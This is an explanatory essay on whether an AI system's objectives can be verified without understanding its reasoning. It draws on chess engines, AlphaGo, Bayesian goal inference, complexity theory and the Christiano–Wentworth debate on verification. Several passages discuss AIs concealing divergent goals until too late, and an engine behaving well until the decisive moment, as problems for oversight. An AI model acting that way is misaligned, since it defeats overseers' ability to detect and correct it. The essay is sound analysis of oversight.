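# Can we tell what a machine wants without understanding how it gets it? Verification arguments and the reading of machine motives

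## What is the argument that a machine's motives are easier to read than its plans?

The best chess engines, which are programs that choose chess moves, have beaten the best human players for many years. Someone who loses to one can replay the game, study the move where the engine gave up a knight for no obvious gain, and still have no idea why the move was good. But that person can immediately say that the engine was trying to win.

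Some researchers in AI safety, the field that studies how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm, think the same could hold for much more powerful machines. Such machines may come to know things and make plans that no person can follow. If people could still tell what a machine was after, as the losing player can, then perhaps they could tell whether it was safe without understanding how it thinks. A reader commenting on an essay at Asimov Press, which publishes writing about science, gave the chess half of the thought in a few words: however far a player's strategies are beyond us, "the destination is legible, if nothing else." (The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had earlier made a similar point about playing Garry Kasparov.)

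A system's *objective* is the outcome that its choices work to bring about. The engine's objective is to win the game. A *motive* is the objective that explains a particular action, and it may differ from the objective that somebody assigned. If a car dealer tells a salesman to find each customer the right car, but the salesman steers a customer towards the car with the highest commission, his motive is the commission. A *plan* is the sequence of actions by which a system pursues its objective, or its policy, which is a rule that gives an action for every situation. The engine's plan includes the loss of the knight and the moves it had prepared to follow.

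*Generation* means producing a solution, a plan or an objective that meets a given standard. *Verification* means checking whether an existing one meets it. Writing a sonnet that scans is generation, and reading one aloud to check whether it scans is verification.

The last two terms concern what goes on inside the machine. Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks, which are very large mathematical functions. Their behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which an automatic training process adjusts and no programmer writes by hand. A network's *internals* are its weights and its activations, the intermediate values it computes on the way to an answer. Its outputs, such as a move or a sentence, are not part of its internals. *Interpretability* is research that tries to explain a network's behaviour from its internals.

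### The objection from alien concepts

Why would anyone want to judge a machine without looking inside it, when looking inside seems like the obvious approach? Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, has argued that looking inside could let developers systematically block jailbreaks, the tricks people use to get a model to ignore its safeguards. Without it, developers have to find each jailbreak by trial and error.

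The most ambitious version of the hope comes from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, as described by Evan Hubinger in the post *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* ("AGI" is artificial general intelligence, a machine roughly as capable as a person at all kinds of tasks). A compiler turns code that people can read into instructions that a computer can run. Olah's idea is to do the reverse and turn a trained network into code that people can read. The code might be as long as the Linux kernel, the core of a major operating system, but it would be faithful to the network and a patient person could understand it.

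The same post gives Olah's forecast of where this stops working. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat larger ones are confusing, and Olah's theory is that they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and so use muddled versions. Models larger than these become clearer again. Olah had found InceptionV1, a well-known image-recognition network, easier to interpret than the weaker AlexNet. He expects this improvement to continue until machines reach about human level. After that, he guesses, they will start to use "still crisp but now quite alien concepts," which people will begin to find hard to follow.

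In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith lists the opacity of neural networks among the reasons it is hard to make sure an advanced AI has safe motives. He adds that better tools may not be enough to solve the problem. Some writers use the phrase "read access" for the ability to inspect a system's motives directly, without inferring them from its behaviour. Carlsmith suspects there may be structural barriers to the understanding that read access requires, because superhuman systems may work with "concepts and thought patterns humans simply aren't in a position to understand." He also raises the possibility that some of what a network computes can't be compressed into any explanation.

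The first of these two worries is that an explanation exists but people lack the concepts to understand it. Been Kim gives a mild human example in her talk *Alignment and Interpretability*. The Korean word *jeong* names a feeling that is more than liking and less than loving, is never romantic, and grows slowly. To understand it properly, a listener first has to learn a good deal about Korean culture. People can do that, but it is much less clear whether they could learn enough to understand a concept that a superhuman machine had worked out for itself.

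The second worry is that there may be no explanation to learn. In *Challenge*, Daniel Filan dared his readers to know everything that the best go-playing program knows about go. Someone who succeeded could predict how the program would respond to an unfamiliar strategy without running it, and could write a new program that plays just like it without copying its numbers. One commenter replied that a lot of the program's knowledge might be of the form "add up these 20,000 features of the board, each with its own weight, and the total predicts who will win." The weights would be whatever numbers predict best, and there needn't be any shorter reason behind them. Another commenter brought up chess endgame tables, which list the correct result for every position with only a few pieces left. Anybody can learn how a computer builds such a table, but it is unclear what it would mean to understand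 the table beyond that.

In the interpretability paper *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report clear evidence that a chess network considers future moves when choosing its current one. But a losing player who learns this still doesn't know why the knight had to be given up.

Suppose the objection is right, and people will never understand the internals of a superhuman system. Could they still find out whether it is safe? Filan put nearly the same question to his sceptical commenters. One of the claims he asked them to accept or reject was that people could be confident that advanced AI poses no threat to humanity's existence even if they couldn't meet his challenge. Someone who argues from motives accepts that claim, and can still agree with almost everything the objector says about alien concepts.

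### The premises

Written out in steps, the argument goes like this:

1. Whether a powerful AI system is safe turns on what it is trying to do.
2. People can find out what a system is trying to do without following the reasoning by which it does it.
3. Once people have found the objective, they can judge whether it is acceptable.
4. Judging something is in general easier than producing it.

Therefore people can tell whether a system is safe even if its knowledge and its plans are beyond them.

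The conclusion needs only the first three premises. The fourth is meant to make the second and third believable for machines that nobody has seen yet. The losing player's success shows that a person can name the objective of one superhuman system. If judging is generally easier than producing, there is some reason to expect that people could also do this for the next system, and for one far more capable than that.

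Carlsmith gives a reason for the first premise. Developers of a very capable system want to know whether it would try to seize control if it had a real opportunity. They can't test this by giving it one, because if the system takes it, they may not get a second try. So once such opportunities come up in ordinary use, people are relying on the system to turn them down, and whether it does depends on what it wants. Carlsmith's later essay, *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, treats a system's motivations and its options as two separate things that people can try to control. A machine with no dangerous options is safe whatever its objective, so the first premise has to be about machines that have such options.

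The second premise is based on how people already judge one another's motives. Carlsmith says he is quite confident that his best friend Bob wouldn't kill him given the chance, although Bob has never had the chance and nobody has scanned his brain to check. Neuroscience offers very little help in predicting such behavior and has not produced anything like a dependable brain-based lie detector. People learn much of what they know about each other's motives by watching what others do, with some help from introspection, which gives them an idea of what it is like to have a human mind.

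The usual example for the third premise is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary machine whose only objective is to have as many paperclips in the world as possible. This objective takes one line to state, and a person who knows nothing about metallurgy or logistics can quickly see that a very powerful machine pursuing it would be dangerous.

But the example relies on the word "paperclip," so the objection from alien concepts can return in a stronger form. *Will AGI Learn Alien Concepts?* (2024) points out that an agent's goals are specified in terms of its model of the world, so even the paperclip maximiser needs a model with paperclips in it. In its view, we know very little about what it would take for a machine's model to pick out paperclips at all. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky*, John Wentworth summarises Yudkowsky's more pessimistic view, which is that the goals of powerful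 AIs will themselves belong to a fundamentally alien ontology, meaning a different basic set of things and categories into which the machine divides the world. A faithful translation of a human concept into the machine's internal language would then be very long. On this view, the machines would also be clever enough to know that their goals would diverge from ours, and would have a reason to hide this until it was too late for us. If only the *plans* are alien, defenders of the argument can answer the objection. But if the objective is alien too, premises 2 and 3 are both in doubt, because people would have to recognise and then evaluate something they have no words for.

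The fourth premise, that checking an answer is easier than finding it, is often stated as a slogan. A second reader at Asimov Press, considering what to do if an AI announced that some molecule cures Alzheimer's disease, suggested asking how it had reached that conclusion and then testing the claim, since "checking is often way easier" than finding the answer. Carlsmith mentions the same gap between evaluating and generating as one way a weaker but more trusted AI might supervise a stronger one. People who want a more rigorous basis for the premise cite NP, the class of problems in computer science whose solutions a computer can check quickly.

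### Three tasks under one slogan

The two readers at Asimov Press were talking about different jobs. The first meant working out what a player wants, and the second meant testing whether a proposed answer is any good. "Judging is easier than producing" sounds equally natural for both jobs, and it is easy to confuse them. There are three jobs in all, and a client with a lawyer may have to do all of them.

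Suppose a woman hires a lawyer for her divorce, and he keeps telling her to refuse the other side's offers. She has to infer his motive from what he says and does. This task, *finding the objective*, looks more like generation than verification, because nobody has given her an answer to check. If a friend warns her that the lawyer must want either the best result for her or more billable hours, her job gets easier, because she can look for evidence that tells the two apart.

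Now suppose the lawyer tells her, truthfully, that he is going for sole custody of the children. She no longer has to work out his objective, but she still has to decide whether she ought to want it. This is *judging whether a known objective is acceptable*. Her doubts would be about her children, their father, and what the next ten years should look like, so knowing more law wouldn't help her much.

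Finally, suppose they agree on the aim, and he proposes to ask for an early hearing and to call her former employer as a witness. *Judging whether a plan will have good effects* means working out both whether it will succeed and what else it will do. This plan might win the case but leave the parents unable to speak to each other. To judge it well, she may need to know nearly as much as the lawyer does, or pay a second lawyer to tell her.

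Success at one of these jobs doesn't carry over to the next. She can be right that her lawyer is honest, and right to want what he is trying to get for her, and still let him go ahead with a plan that ruins her. People who worry about supervising advanced AI often worry about the third job in particular. Carlsmith asks whether a giant team of average gig workers could figure out how to evaluate string theory research, and he thinks that a wide enough gap in ability could be a deep barrier. When people can't evaluate an output, he says, their confidence in it has to come from what they know about the process that produced it. Proponents of the argument from motives hope that knowing the objective will provide enough confidence for people who can do the first two jobs to get by without the third.

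Different evidence bears on each premise. We can test the fourth, a general claim about checking and finding, using complexity theory, the branch of computer science that measures how much work problems take. The third depends on whether people who knew a powerful system's objective could tell if it was good or bad. The first premise matters here too, because a system with an acceptable objective might still do a lot of damage while pursuing it.

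The second premise needs the most testing. Is it easier to work out an agent's goal than to plan as well as the agent does? Can behaviour single out one objective when several might fit everything an observer has seen? What happens when the stronger player hides its aim? Can researchers read an objective from a network whose knowledge they can't follow, and what have they found when they looked for the motives of actual language models? Whether a motive is easier to judge than a plan in a given case depends on all four premises. The chess engine is the natural case to start with, because the second premise plainly holds there. A player who loses to the engine still knows its goal, and the source of that knowledge matters a good deal.

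## Why is it easy to say what a chess engine is trying to do?

The player who lost to the engine knew before the game began that it was trying to win, because she had downloaded a chess program and people design chess programs to win. She could hardly have inferred this from its moves, since she didn't understand them.

Yudkowsky gives a similar example in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008). He imagines a game between Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, and a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their play. If he has to guess the next move, he can only pick the one that looks best to him, and he would pick the same one whichever man was playing. He says that in believing Kasparov is the better player, he expects the game to end in one of the positions that count as a win for Kasparov. There are a vast number of these and he has no idea which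 it will be, but the prediction has some content because it could turn out false.

He compares this with getting a ride to the airport from a friend in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict each turn, but he is sure they will get to the airport. To be sure of that, he has to know that his friend wants him to catch the flight, plans well enough to get him there, and knows the city well enough to drive in it.

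In both cases Yudkowsky starts with the goal and works forward to the result. He says so himself: he can predict the outcome because he knows what Kasparov is after. One of his readers pressed the point while answering a sceptic, who had objected that a pinball always ends up in the hole at the bottom and nobody calls gravity a genius. The reader replied that someone who knew the odds of every bounce could work out where the ball would finish without thinking about its destination at all. With Kasparov, odds for each move aren't enough, and you also "need to know that Kasparov is trying to win." (Strictly, a complete table of how likely Kasparov was to play each move in every possible position would do as well. But nobody has such a table, and a weak spectator's guesses are the same for Kasparov as for Mr. G.)

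The second premise of the argument from motives depends on the opposite inference, from what a system does to what it wants. If I know that Kasparov wants to win, I can say how the game will probably end. That doesn't mean someone who had never heard of chess could work out what he wanted by watching him.

Another of Yudkowsky's readers described how that might work. If someone sets a thermostat to 20°C, the heating goes on and off at times nobody can predict, because they depend on the weather and on how many people are in the room, but the temperature stays at 20°C. An observer who can't open the box can still tell that there is a control system inside, because the result stays the same while the actions vary. This also helps distinguish Kasparov from the pinball. If somebody blocks the hole, the ball just stops somewhere else, and water won't flow uphill first to get lower later. Kasparov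 will give up a piece to win the game, and if his opponent closes off one line of attack, he will look for another.

### Dennett's chess computer

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already used a chess computer to explain this kind of prediction in *Intentional Systems* (1971). He describes three ways an opponent could predict the machine's next move. From the *physical stance*, she would trace the electricity through the circuits until the computer printed something. This would work in principle but would be a "pointless and herculean labor." From the *design stance*, she would follow the program's instructions and assume that nothing breaks down. Dennett says that by 1971 the best chess computers were too complex for even their own designers to predict this way.

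The remaining option was the *intentional stance*. The opponent treats the machine as a rational player, works out the best move given its goals, the rules and the information it has, and expects it to play that move. Dennett claims only that people can predict the computer's behaviour by ascribing beliefs and desires to it, whether or not it really has them, and that for the best machines of the day no other method was manageable.

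The opponent has to assume the machine's goals, along with the rules, before she can make this calculation. Dennett calls the resulting predictions "very precarious," partly because she may not know what goals and information the machine has, and partly because she may be worse than the machine at finding the best move. A modern engine will always be better at this than she is, so she can't use the intentional stance to predict its moves. She can only predict the result, as Yudkowsky does with Kasparov.

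To consider goals that nobody supplied, Dennett imagines a distant planet of creatures very unlike people. If they evolved by natural selection, an observer can assume that they are built to survive and multiply, and can interpret their particular desires accordingly. He admits that this reasoning is circular. Observers use the creatures' beliefs to work out which desires would explain their behaviour, and use those desires to work out the beliefs, so something outside the circle has to constrain both. For the aliens this is mainly natural selection, while for the chess computer it is the rules of chess and the programmer who wrote the machine to play by them.

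### One win, two wins

How much could the games alone tell an observer? Suppose that she knows the rules and has three hypotheses about an unfamiliar engine: it is trying to win, it is trying to lose, or it is moving at random. She thinks the three equally likely. She also expects that against a club player an engine that was trying to win would win 99% of its games, one that was trying to lose would win 1%, and one that moved at random would win 2%. (The last figure is generous to random play. To keep the sums simple, there are no draws.)

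Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, says what she should think after a game. She multiplies the starting probability of each hypothesis, its *prior*, by the chance that the hypothesis gave to what happened. Then she divides by the total so that the answers add up to one. Here the priors are equal and cancel out, so after one win the probability that the engine is trying to win is

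0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 + 0.02) ≈ 0.97.

After a second win she squares each of the three chances:

0.9801 / (0.9801 + 0.0001 + 0.0004) ≈ 0.9995.

So after two games she is all but certain, and she hasn't understood a single move.

The engine's strength makes its goal much easier to identify. If it played like a beginner and beat club players only 5% of the time when trying to win, the first game would most likely end in a loss. A loss is about equally probable whether the engine is trying to win (95%), trying to lose (99%) or moving at random (98%), so the observer would still put "trying to win" at about 33%, where she started. A strong engine's wins are better evidence because it is very hard to beat a club player by accident. In chess, then, greater ability makes an engine's objective easier to read even as it makes its moves harder to read. This is probably the strongest support the chess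 example gives the argument from motives.

But she only considered three hypotheses. Let her add a fourth: the engine tries to win except in one kind of position, which hasn't come up yet. It might try to lose whenever each side has promoted a pawn to a knight, say, which hardly ever happens. In every game without such a position this engine plays exactly like one that simply tries to win, and it wins 99% of the time too. If all four hypotheses start out equal, one win puts each of these two at about 49%. More wins take them both towards 50%, where they stay. The odds between them after *n* wins are

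(prior of "tries to win" × 0.99ⁿ) / (prior of "tries to win, with an exception" × 0.99ⁿ),

and the 0.99ⁿ cancels whatever *n* is. If the observer began by thinking the exception a thousand times less likely than plain trying to win, then she will still think it a thousand times less likely after a million such wins. That may be a perfectly sensible thing to think, but she brought it with her and the games did nothing to support it. (Rival objectives that fit all the evidence are a problem well beyond chess.)

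### What chess gives the observer for free

Chess makes it easy for an observer to infer the engine's objective in at least six ways. She has a short list of candidate objectives, and the rules define the outcome she is looking for. Games are short, and she can watch as many as she likes. A designer chose the engine's objective, and the engine has no reason to hide it. These advantages differ in importance, and the same arithmetic gives a rough idea of how much each contributes to the inference.

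The length of the list matters less than one might expect. Suppose the observer has a thousand equally likely objectives to consider. One would lead the engine to win 99% of its games, and each of the others would lead it to win 2%. If the first is correct, its probability rises to about 5% after one win, 71% after two and 99% after three. The observer has more trouble when several objectives on the list all predict wins. If ten of the thousand predict them equally well, no run of wins can raise the probability of any of the ten above 10%. For example, engines that try to win, to win quickly, or to win without losing their queen might all beat the club player every time. The earlier list of three objectives was so helpful because it left out alternatives like these.

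The rules of chess define checkmate, so nobody has to argue about who won. If the observer had to judge this by eye and got it wrong at random in three games out of ten, one apparent win would raise her confidence that the engine was trying to win to only 53%. She would need five in a row to reach the 97% that she got from one clear win. Random errors would only slow her down, but being consistently wrong about what counted as winning would be much worse, because more games wouldn't correct her. The commenter at Asimov Press who called the chess player's destination legible was contrasting chess with science on this point. A machine can prove that it is better than you at chess by beating you, but if it understood the world in a way you never could, it might have no way to prove that to you.

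Short games matter because an observer may draw the wrong conclusion about the engine's goal before the game ends. When the engine gives up a knight for no obvious gain, it looks to a club player as if it is either trying to lose or not thinking at all. Suppose she considers the sacrifice ten times as likely under either of those explanations as it would be if the engine were trying to win. In the middle of the game she would put "trying to win" at about 5%, and the engine's victory an hour later would raise that to 77%. If a game took thirty years, she could be wrong about the engine's goal for most of that time.

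When there are only three hypotheses, watching more games adds little, because one win already provides nearly all the evidence needed to choose between them. More games are more useful for finding exceptions. If the exception arises in a kind of position that comes up in one game in a hundred, 500 games will almost certainly include it (the chance that they don't is under 1%), but they will almost certainly miss one that comes up in one game in a million.

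To judge whether the engine's goal has rare exceptions, she has to rely on the designer. People who write chess engines have no motive to put in a clause about promoted knights, and they can tell her what they did put in. In the calculation, this knowledge goes into the priors, which alone separate an engine that tries to win from one that tries to win with a rare exception, because the wins fit both equally well. But designers can only vouch for the objective they assigned, and whether the machine ended up with that objective depends on whether the programming or training worked as intended.

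The engine also gains nothing by hiding its aim, as human players sometimes do. A father may pretend to try while losing to his small daughter, and a hustler loses low-stakes games so that somebody will play him for money. If an engine reversed the hustler's trick, it would win every game until the one that mattered, then lose that one on purpose. An honest engine would also have won the earlier games, so an observer couldn't use them to tell which kind she was watching. This is the earlier hypothesis with the exception, but here the player chooses when the exception occurs.

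### The points that AlphaGo gave away

"Trying to win" is also a coarse description. Another reader at Asimov Press remarked that the goal in a game of chess is to win, but the purpose of playing is generally to have fun, learn and unwind. Even two machines that are both trying to win can have different objectives. People found this out in March 2016, when AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best go players, by four games to one in Seoul.

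In go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid, and broadly speaking, the one who surrounds more territory wins. A win by half a point counts as much as a win by fifty. Everybody watching AlphaGo knew it was trying to win, but some thought it was making mistakes.

The professional Younggil An called AlphaGo's 80th move in the first game against Lee Sedol "slack." In *Four More Games*, Anders Kierulf wasn't sure whether to trust the commentary, because the program might have already calculated that it was winning and been clearing up an area where something could still go wrong. Tanguy Chouard, who reported on the match for *Nature*, wrote that AlphaGo sometimes played moves that lost material because it was maximising its chance of reaching a winning position, whereas human players tend to maximise territory. The vice president of the American Go Association told him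 that some of these moves may have fooled Lee into underestimating the program at the start of the match.

AlphaGo's training rewarded winning, regardless of the margin. Silver and colleagues (2016), who built the program at DeepMind, first trained a network to predict the moves of human experts. Because a network can be good at predicting expert moves without being good at winning, they then had it play against itself and used the results to adjust it "towards the correct goal of winning games." They also trained a second network to predict the winner from a given position, and AlphaGo chose its moves with a search that combined the two. In May 2017 the program beat Ke Jie, then the world's top player, by half a point, the smallest margin possible. VentureBeat's *Google's AlphaGo barely beat the top Go player because it avoids risks* (2017) quotes DeepMind's founder, Demis Hassabis, as saying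 at the press conference that AlphaGo "always tries to maximize its probability of winning" rather than the size of the win.

People who know this much can still get the objective slightly wrong. Two days after AlphaGo's match with Lee, Irpan (2016) disputed the popular explanation that the program would choose a move that wins by one point 90% of the time over a move that wins by ten points 80% of the time. That explanation suggests that points are a secondary goal. According to Irpan, the program gets no information about the margin, only whether the result is a win, a loss or a draw. He advised readers to suspect that apparent endgame mistakes were "consolidation," meaning moves that reduce the overall uncertainty.

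The correction matters when two moves are both certain to win. A program that put winning first and points second would take the bigger win, but AlphaGo's objective favors neither move, so it may give away points without making its win any safer. There are therefore at least three possible objectives: to win by as much as possible, to put winning first and points second, and just to win. A strong enough program with any of them would have beaten Lee Sedol.

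The difference had practical consequences. At the 2017 event in China where AlphaGo beat Ke, David Silver of DeepMind warned that the handicaps he was quoting for the program (the extra stones a weaker player gets at the start) might not convert directly into human ones. Okun, reporting from the event, says professionals suggested this was because AlphaGo tends to play slowly when it is ahead, so with a three-stone start it might give its opponent plenty of chances to catch up.

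Dennett observed that when we wrongly predict what somebody will do, we usually revise our idea of what he knows or wants before we doubt that he is rational. Some of AlphaGo's critics did the opposite. They kept assuming that its goal was a big win and concluded that the move was bad. They would have needed to know who was winning to recognise a slack move as the caution of a player who was ahead, and often they couldn't tell. After the second game, the American Go E-Journal reported, Hassabis said that AlphaGo had been confident of victory from the midpoint, when the professional commentators still couldn't say which player was in front. Anyone could see that AlphaGo was trying to win, but an observer needed some of the skill at go she was hoping to do without to see from the moves that it wasn't trying to win by a large margin.

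It was harder still because some of the strange moves may really have been mistakes. In the fifth game AlphaGo seemed close to winning a big fight when, at move 58, it played an exchange that let a group of its own stones die. In *Challenge Match*, the commentary DeepMind published, Fan, Gu and Zhou (2016) ask whether this was another critical blunder like the one in the fourth game. The program's records showed that its estimate of its chance of winning had barely changed. Ten moves later the estimate was above 70%, and by move 144 it was 92%. Lee was pleased with what he had gained, and Fan thinks this is the main reason he played too safely at move 79, perhaps the move he regretted most in the match. But a steady estimate only shows that AlphaGo didn't register a loss, and Fan grants that it may have missed a chance to settle the game immediately.

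Lee won the fourth game. According to Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, once AlphaGo fell behind, it began to play moves that made no sense, including threats that Lee could easily refute and that lost AlphaGo points or future opportunities. This partly fits the objective, because a player who cares only about winning has no reason to limit the margin of defeat, and a bad threat still works if the opponent overlooks it. But Fan also describes the program as confused in that game. A move that throws away points could come from an unfamiliar objective, an error, or both, and it looks much the same on the board in each case. Fan could partly tell these apart because he had the program's own estimates to consult, whereas Lee could see only the board.

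## Does complexity theory show that checking is easier than finding?

The losing chess player could rely on the engine's designer to tell her what it was for. If nobody can vouch for a machine's objective, the argument from motives depends much more on its fourth premise, that judging something is in general easier than producing it. People who want to support this premise with mathematics usually turn to complexity theory, especially the problem classes P and NP.

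### Certificates

The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives an example in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity. Suppose you work at Meta, and Mark Zuckerberg asks you to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. You have the complete record of who is friends with whom. You could try every group of 300, but there are far too many, and nobody knows a significantly faster method. If a colleague hands you a list of 300 names, though, you only have to look up 44,850 pairs to check it, which a computer can do in a moment.

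The colleague's list is a *certificate*, a short piece of evidence that lets a checker confirm a claim quickly.

*P* is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. *NP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. MIT Technology Review's *The 50-year-old problem that eludes theoretical computer science* (2021) gives jigsaw puzzles and sudoku as everyday examples. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a checker who can quickly solve the problem doesn't need a certificate.

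The standard NP problem is satisfiability. It starts with a formula such as

(A or B or not C) and (not A or C or D),

in which each letter can be true or false. The problem is to say whether some choice of values, called an assignment, makes the whole formula true. With 50 letters there are 2⁵⁰ assignments, or about 10¹⁵. A computer that tried a billion of them per second might need 13 days to get through them all. With 100 letters it might need 40 trillion years. But if somebody supplies an assignment, the computer can check it in one pass over the formula, and doubling the length of the formula only doubles the work.

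Now suppose that no assignment works. A list of all 10¹⁵ failed assignments would prove this, but it wouldn't be short. Some formulas contain an obvious contradiction, such as "A and not A," and pointing to it is enough. But nobody knows a kind of short certificate that exists for every formula with no working assignment, and most complexity theorists believe there isn't one.

*coNP* is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "no" has a certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time. "Is this formula impossible to satisfy?" belongs to coNP, because a single assignment that satisfies the formula proves that the answer is no. So a claim that something exists can be easy to confirm, while the claim that no such thing exists can be easy to refute but hard to confirm.

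### A gap that nobody has proved

Satisfiability may only look hard because nobody has found the right method. This has happened with other problems. Computer scientists have known since the mid-1970s that testing whether a number is prime is in NP. MIT Technology Review recounts that in 2002, three researchers at the Indian Institute of Technology Kanpur showed that it is also in P.

The conjecture that P and NP are different classes, written P ≠ NP, would rule this out for satisfiability, but nobody has proved it. In *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), Bill Gasarch gives two reasons for believing it. The first is that many people have looked for a fast method and failed. The second, which he finds more persuasive, is that a fast method for satisfiability would give a fast method for every other problem in NP. He says neither reason is a proof.

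The gap has recently turned out to be narrower than most researchers thought. The exponential-time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, holds that for formulas like the one above, with three letters in each bracket, the time needed grows at least as fast as 2^(cn), where *n* is the number of letters and *c* is some fixed positive number. In October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that this is false, and Anthropic released its own. Fortnow, in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), wrote that he hadn't verified the proof but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast." Apart from a polynomial factor, OpenAI's algorithm takes time

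2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The exponent grows a little more slowly than *n*, which is enough to refute the hypothesis. But the running time still grows faster than every polynomial, so P ≠ NP could still be true.

Scott Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, wrote that this result had lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP from 97% to 95%. He raised it to 96% in November, when the same two companies released proofs of a related algebraic conjecture.

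Even if someone proved P ≠ NP, we would learn less about everyday checking than the slogan suggests, because the conjecture is about worst cases. It implies that no method is fast on *every* formula. As Fortnow points out, it could be true even if the programs people already use to solve satisfiability work well on the formulas they care about. P could also equal NP through an algorithm too slow to use.

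### Christiano and Wentworth

Most people who think that checking is easier than finding didn't get the idea from Boolean formulas. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano thinks it holds essentially all the time, and he defends it with examples from a range of fields, though he says he has worked in only a few. He says it is easier to recognise a good computer science paper than to write one, and easier to see that general relativity explains the evidence than to come up with the theory. He thinks the same of software, computer chips and even philosophy, though he admits that the evidence in philosophy is less objective. Some of his examples come with conditions, such as that the person checking the software can use it, get clear explanations from the programmer, and ask for good tests.

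Wentworth replied that people who argue from P and NP are looking at a biased sample, because NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check. The conjecture that P ≠ NP therefore supports something like "when checking is easy, checking is easier than finding," which is a much less impressive claim.

He also gave a counterexample, in which finding is easier than checking. Some computer programs eventually stop, and others run forever. It is easy to write one that stops, such as a program that prints "hello". But Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no general procedure can decide whether any given program will stop, as Scientific American's *Why is Turing's halting problem unsolvable?* explains. A common argument is that if such a procedure existed, somebody could write a program that applies the procedure to its own code and does the opposite of whatever it predicts.

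Christiano thought this compared the wrong things. Making a pile of sand more than six inches tall is easy, he said, but checking one that is 6.0000001 inches tall takes very precise instruments. That doesn't make tall piles hard to verify, because you can ask for a taller one. In the same way, if you ask for a program that stops and get one that stops only if it finds a contradiction in arithmetic, you can ask for a clearer one.

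I think Christiano is right that the halting example compares an easy case of one task with the hardest cases of the other.

The reply fits what computer scientists find when they compare the two tasks on the same kind of problem. *Program Analysis Is Harder Than Verification*, by Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato, concludes that finding true statements about what a program does is harder than checking statements already proposed.

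Wentworth answered that checking gets hard when somebody may be trying to fool the checker, because her method must then work on anything she might receive, including things designed to get past her. He said reviewing a paper is easier than writing one only because reviewers don't have to catch every problem, and that almost nobody would feel competent to review if missing one meant a death sentence. Christiano replied that under such a rule nobody would be competent to write papers either, and that people can delegate work as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching a cheat.

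They then discussed software security, where an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while a defender has to look everywhere. But Christiano argued that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone points to it, so AI systems could help by pointing flaws out. He had looked at entries to a contest for innocent-looking programs that hide malicious behaviour, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once shown where to look.

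Wentworth wasn't reassured, because people would mostly fail to notice any flaws that they couldn't confirm even after someone pointed them out. Christiano suggested looking for intermediate cases, such as flaws that take an hour, ten hours or a hundred hours to confirm. Even if Alice can't explain why something is a vulnerability, she can prove that it is one by breaking into the system.

Another reader raised a problem that matters a great deal for reading motives. Suppose an AI points out a bug, a programmer confirms and fixes it, and they repeat this many times. Each step may be easy, but the programmer wants to know that no bugs are left, and she can never quite establish that by confirming one bug after another.

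### Refrigerators and answer keys

Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He expects that if he researched almost any object in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, desk or refrigerator, he would find a flaw that he hadn't noticed and would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix flaws that buyers don't notice. He expects the same problem if people delegate AI safety work to AI systems, because the results may be bad in ways that people don't know to look for. Christiano is much more hopeful about such delegation, and Wentworth traces the difference to how easy they each think verification is. He puts "approximately-zero probability" on Christiano being basically right about this.

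One commenter objected that when he looks into popular products, he mostly learns about good features he hadn't appreciated. And a buyer with an hour to spend only needs to choose something that makes his life better, not find every possible improvement.

Another commenter on the essay returns to NP with the example of choosing the refrigerator that is best by your own long-term values. To treat this as a satisfiability problem, you would have to write a formula that is true only for that refrigerator, and you have no idea how to do that. Even a mathematical proof that one model was the best wouldn't help much, because you couldn't tell whether it made the right assumptions about your values. The commenter also describes a product that works only if all 100 workers do their jobs correctly. If it fails, a worker may be unable to tell, even afterwards, whether she did her own job correctly.

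A reply argued that choosing a refrigerator isn't a problem in the mathematical sense, so it can't be a hard problem outside NP. Counting the assignments that satisfy a formula is probably harder than anything in NP, but we can still define the right answer exactly and describe a slow way to find it, which nobody can do for choosing a refrigerator. If the reply is right, complexity theory supports neither side in cases like this one.

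In September 2026, OpenAI announced an AI-written solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations that describe how fluids flow. According to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026), mathematicians believed the 166-page proof was correct but found it very hard to learn anything from it. This gives some support to the argument from motives, which requires that people can trust a conclusion without following how a machine reached it.

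But someone still has to state the conclusion. Researchers often translate proofs into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026), Gasarch warns that a mistake in the translation could mean Lean checks a different theorem from the one people intended. Anthropic's own documentation for its proof of the algebraic conjecture that cheered Aaronson includes a similar caution, NDTV reports in *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*. A mathematician can at least read the formal statement and compare it with the theorem she wanted. It is much less clear what formal statement would capture "this machine has an acceptable objective."

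In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei lists tasks on both sides of the dispute. A team of engineers needs years to write the code behind Instagram, but anyone can quickly check whether the site works. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work as adding them. Some things take longer to check than to produce. Anyone can propose that people eat only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether this is good for them would take years.

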